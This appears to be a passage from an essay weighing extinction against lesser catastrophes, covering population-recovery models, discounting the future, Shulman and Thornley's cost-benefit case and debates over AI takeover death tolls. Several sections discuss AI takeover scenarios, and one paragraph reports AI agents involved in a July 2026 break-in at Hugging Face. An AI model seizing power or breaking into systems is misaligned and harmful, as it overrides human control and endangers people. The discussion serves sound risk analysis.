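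Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters by their "long-term value ratio," which is the percentage of all current and future lives that a disaster would prevent or cut short, divided by the percentage of current lives it would end. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because both percentages are 100. A disaster that killed 10 percent of people would have a ratio near zero if the population soon returned to its old path, and a ratio of 1 if it stayed 10 percent lower forever. Alexandrie and Eden show that a donor who cares about the long term should favor reducing the dangers with the highest ratios, provided governments have already allocated their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same number of current lives whichever danger it is spent on. Governments are rarely this consistent, so reducing a danger they have neglected could be worth more than its ratio would indicate.

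They compare three models of how many children people have:

- **Malthusian model.** Natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land and other resources, so people have more children until the population reaches its old limit.
- **Social norms.** People aim for the family size their culture considers normal. If half of humanity died, the survivors would have no reason to have larger families, and the population would stay half as large as it would otherwise have been.
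- **Barro-Becker model.** Parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money. Survivors are richer, which encourages them to have children, but their wages are also higher, so time away from work costs them more.

Population recovery is certain only in the Malthusian model. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which summarizes the 2025 edition of Alexandrie and Eden's work, describes a version of the Barro-Becker model in which disasters that kill more than about 13 percent of people reduce the long-run population by an even larger percentage. The long-run loss is greatest relative to the initial loss when about 35 percent die. It is then just under 2.4 times the initial loss, which implies a permanent fall of roughly 80 percent. Alexandrie and Eden say only that such cases could exist.

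How a disaster unfolds also affects recovery. Alexandrie distinguishes a disease, which kills people but leaves their buildings and machines, from a disaster that destroys everything in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as much to work with as before. Wages and birth rates would be the same as without the war, so the population would stay half as large as it would otherwise have been. This would be true even in the Malthusian model if the war also destroyed half of all natural resources.

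Applied to X and Y, this reverses the result. The collapse kills 4 billion of 8 billion people. If the population then stayed half as large forever, the collapse would also cost 0.5E. By halving the deaths, Y would halve that loss as well, and its gain would be

0.04 × (2 + 1 + 0.25E) = 0.12 + 0.01E

This is larger than X's 0.08 + 0.01E for every value of E, so someone who believed in an enormous future but not in recovery would choose to soften the collapse.

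The argument is weakest in its assumption that the population gap would last forever. A gap that closed after 10,000 years would affect only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future, and Europe recovered from the Black Death far sooner than that. Most rich and middle-income countries now have too few births to replace their populations, which counts against a quick recovery. But natural selection could eventually favor people who want large families, and AI-driven growth could run into limits on land and energy, so that the Malthusian model would apply again. Alexandrie and Eden show that people who rank extinction far above every other disaster need a theory of how populations recover, but not that norms about family size could hold a population down for a billion years.

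Alexandrie and Eden also use their models to estimate the effect of saving a life with bed nets and giving the survivor's region an average person's share of capital, which would cost about $45,000 in total. If this raised the population permanently, each $100 would add about 275 billion future lives, roughly a thousand times as many as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for spending on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this estimate literally. It mainly shows that almost any permanent effect, however doubtful, can outrank everything else when it is multiplied by 10²⁴ future lives.

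Real measures also overlap more than X and Y do. According to the summary of the 2025 edition, a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks together. Measures therefore differ less than their labels suggest, though this doesn't show which one is best.

### Reasons to give the future less weight

On a person-affecting view, preventing a happy person's existence harms nobody, so E is zero and Y ranks above X, by 0.12 to 0.08. But X would still save an expected 80 million lives. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* similarly argues that the billions of early deaths in an extinction could justify spending a lot on even a fairly small reduction in the risk.

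The same view can also count against slowing AI down. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 0.06 units. Someone who counted only the 8 billion people alive now would accept the delay only if it cut the chance of killing everyone by at least about three-quarters of a percentage point. With E at 10 million, a cut of six in a billion would be enough. This assumes very optimistic medical benefits from AI, but the example shows that the value of the future can affect how much risk people accept as well as which risks they work on.

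Others doubt that the future would be good. For instance, if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals, there could be vastly more suffering than today, and E would be negative. X would do no net good at E = −8 and would do harm below that. Y's basic gain of 0.12 doesn't depend on E, so people who disagree about whether the future will be wonderful or terrible can still agree on Y. If Y also saved humanity from extinction, they could disagree about it, but in the 20 percent version only if some of them put E below −60.

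Avoiding one extinction also might not secure the future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that lowering this risk mainly makes worlds with almost no value less likely. The probability removed from those worlds may go to worlds that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later.

If humanity faced a 10 percent chance of extinction in every later century, it would last about ten more centuries on average. With ten billion people born in each, E would be about 100, a hundred-thousandth of the billion-year figure. X would still gain 1.08, while Y, with the extinction share at 20 percent, would gain only 0.32. The future can therefore still matter more than the process even when doubts about later survival make it much less important. E would fall below 5 only if humanity were likely to die out very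 soon anyway, or if future lives counted for much less than present ones. E could rise again if humanity became much safer after this century.

Many people are unsure which of these views is right. They could average E across the views, weighted by their confidence in each. Someone 99 percent sure that E is zero and 1 percent sure that it is 10 million would get an average of 100,000, and would choose X despite being almost certain that only present people matter. They could instead divide their money in proportion to their confidence in each view, which would send 99 percent of it to Y. Averaging gives great weight to whichever view involves the largest numbers, while dividing the money could leave a huge loss almost unaddressed if the less likely view is true. Neither method is obviously correct, and the choice between them can matter more than another decade of research on how deadly a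 collapse would be.

### Shulman and Thornley's case from present lives

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments don't have to settle the value of E before acting. If a government believed that the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, it would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley therefore use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to roads and pollution.

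They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 percent figure for a full-scale nuclear war to get a risk of at least 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

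Their proposals include vaccine prototypes for the most dangerous families of viruses, sensors that look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms control, and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation is then:

1. At least five-ninths of people would die in a global catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
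2. For 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefits arrive only after ten years and the government discounts them by 7 percent a year, they are worth $646 billion today.

About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the program's benefits would exceed its costs even if we gave no weight to people born later. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

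The 0.1-point estimate is a judgment, and most of the money would go to biosecurity. But on their figures, the $10 billion they allow for AI safety and governance would pay for itself, even without the rest of the package, if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does could still accept that.

Their method changes the ranking of risks as well as the amount of spending. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, but the chance that it would be an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a very good way to save people now alive but a less effective way to secure the future, although a war could leave humanity more vulnerable to a later disaster. Refuges would save few lives but are a better way to secure the future. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as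 far as citizens were willing to pay, which at $5 per American a year would be $1.65 billion annually.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended putting a higher value on preventing a death from cancer than on preventing an accidental one, partly because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. If a government valued preventing such a death twice as highly, the benefit in their main calculation would rise from $646 billion to almost $1.3 trillion.

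They argue that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the far future, because the best measures would pass either test and each further measure would reduce the risk by less. If that is right, people can disagree about E and still agree on most of the budget, except when money is short. At E = 0, both X and Y could pass a cost-benefit test, but a government that could afford only one would choose Y, while someone who expects an enormous future would choose X.

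### Whether estimates of the death toll matter

Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die in an AI takeover, but he doubts that the share who die should affect many decisions. In his notes for Redwood Research, he writes that people with typical views shouldn't act very differently if they expect 25 percent of people to die instead of 90 percent, or if they think the chance of extinction is 10 percent instead of 90 percent. Levin expects 89 percent to die and agrees that the difference is "not action-guiding" on most views. One critic in the discussion under the notes also agrees, except when the question is whether Yudkowsky and Soares's book is right that everyone would die.

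They are right about anyone who wants to prevent a takeover mainly for the sake of the future. Greenblatt points out that even if everyone survived, people would lose their power and the future would probably be much worse. If a takeover destroys nearly all of E, and E is 10 million, then raising the expected deaths from 2 billion to 7.2 billion increases the total loss by less than a millionth.

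The claim is weaker for people who count only the present generation. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save an expected 20 million lives if the takeover would kill a quarter of people, and 72 million if it would kill 90 percent. Either is an excellent reason to act, but if the same money could save an expected 40 million lives from a natural pandemic, preventing the takeover would be the better use of it only in the second case. The difference between the two takeovers shrinks if survivors' loss of power also counts. For someone who thinks permanent powerlessness is half as bad as death, they would be as bad as 5 billion and 7.6 billion deaths.

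The claim also fails when people choose between dangers. Suppose a government could stop a likely AI takeover only by starting a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people. A government that cared only about the death toll should refuse if the takeover would kill 2 billion people, but might consider the war if the takeover would kill 7.2 billion. Someone who expects humanity's future to be enormous could reach a different answer, because humanity might recover from the war but not from the takeover.

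People who mainly want humans to go on existing have another reason to care about the estimates. They would far prefer a comfortable but powerless humanity to none, so it matters a great deal to them whether the chance of extinction is 10 percent or 90 percent. Someone who values what humanity could achieve might see either extinction or powerlessness as a nearly total failure.

Finally, the death toll matters to anyone working on partial mitigation. Greenblatt notes that measures that don't stop a takeover in the long run could reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. Choosing among those measures requires knowing when people would die and from what. Greenblatt's claim is therefore poor advice about how to prepare for a takeover, though it is reasonable advice about whether to prevent one.

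### Preventing extinction or improving the future

In 2025, people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, held a debate week on a related choice. They voted on whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive.

Several voters in the *Discussion Thread* favored preventing extinction because they didn't think anyone could predict how to improve the distant future. One thought extinction might be among the very few events whose effects would last that long. Another was uneasy about shaping the future at all, because the ideals of a century ago now look bad in many ways. Keeping humanity alive, in this voter's view, is something most moral views recommend. A third thought preventing extinction would attract a much broader coalition.

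Voters on the other side argued that fewer people were working on how to make the future good, and that the rights of digital minds or the design of democratic institutions might offer opportunities. Some didn't think extinction was bad in itself. One wrote that the far future looked bad on average, so making it more likely would multiply the harm. A participant who was asked why they didn't then try to cause extinction replied that this would be hard without breaking good rules such as not lying or killing.

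The question defined "we" as all intelligent life that came from Earth, so an AI that killed every human and carried on could count as survival. For that reason, one voter classed most work on AI risk as improving the future. Another ignored the definition. Some of the disagreement was about how to classify the same alignment research.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, avoid part of this problem by defining survival more strictly. In their model, the expected value of the future is roughly

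Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. Permanent disempowerment could therefore count as a failure to survive even if nobody died. On this analysis, the two goals have comparable priority.

If the chance of surviving is 80 percent and the future would then achieve 10 percent of what it could, the product of Surviving and Flourishing is 0.08. Raising Surviving by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising Flourishing by one point adds 0.008. Working on Flourishing would then be better unless a point of it were more than eight times as hard to gain. If Flourishing were already 80 percent, a point of either would be worth the same. The model shows what the voters disagreed about, but not how hard either task is.

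Neither side of this debate gives the process much weight of its own. If a catastrophe killed 4 billion people and humanity then recovered completely, Surviving would stay the same and Flourishing would hardly change, so the formula would show almost no loss, much like the list of extinction probabilities that leaves out Y. The process would count only if it changed what came afterward. Shulman and Thornley suggest, for example, that a nuclear war might worsen the character of the societies that shape the future. Survivors of a long collapse under heavy surveillance might likewise build a stable but repressive state, which would lower Flourishing without causing extinction.

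### Harms that people already face

Some researchers think the whole comparison gives unlikely disasters too much attention. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that society should first prevent the suffering that existing and nearly finished technology can cause, for example through mass surveillance, manipulation, lost jobs and flawed military systems.

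Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because AI still needs human labor. Each major step toward automating that labor would give people an opportunity to notice the danger and intervene. Governments and researchers also have limited attention, and a law written to stop a future superintelligence might restrict the open release of models, making it harder to expose bias or prevent monopolies today. They would continue some research on extinction but not make it a global priority.

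They compare the argument from extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God, however unlikely hell is, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outrank every ordinary harm. The comparison is a valid objection to treating E as infinite, but if E is finite, the probability still matters.

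Suppose one measure would spare people the equivalent of a million deaths from present harms, and another, at the same cost, would halve the chance of extinction. If E is zero, the second is better only when that chance is above one in 4,000. If E is 10 million, the threshold falls to one in 5 billion. Richards and colleagues could reasonably say that nobody can estimate probabilities that small. But AI researchers often put the chance of extinction many times higher than one in 4,000, so Richards and colleagues also have to defend their claim that extinction is extremely unlikely.

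Later evidence for their case is mixed. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which followed two months of warning signs, suggests that people may not intervene in time. But the AI agents involved still relied entirely on machines that people built and powered, which supports the claim that AI has needed people so far.

Gradual collapse makes the choice between present and future harms less stark. Surveillance, manipulation and unemployment are bad for people now, and they are also among the harms that add up in Kasirzadeh's account. Suppose a policy spares people the equivalent of 10 million deaths from such harms for certain, and also lowers the chance of a collapse from 4 to 3.9 percent. Using the earlier figures, with a quarter of collapses ending in extinction, it gains

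0.01 + 0.001 × (6 + 0.25E) = 0.016 + 0.00025E

At E = 0, most of the gain is relief for people today, but once E passes 16, most of it comes from avoiding the collapse. So people who disagree completely about the future could support the same policy for different reasons.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) thinks that mass unemployment and extinction are basically one issue and would probably happen together, since the argument for extinction begins with AI that can do everything better than people. If so, limits on building such AI could reduce both dangers. Unemployment benefits would help people who lost their jobs but wouldn't make the AI that replaced them safer.
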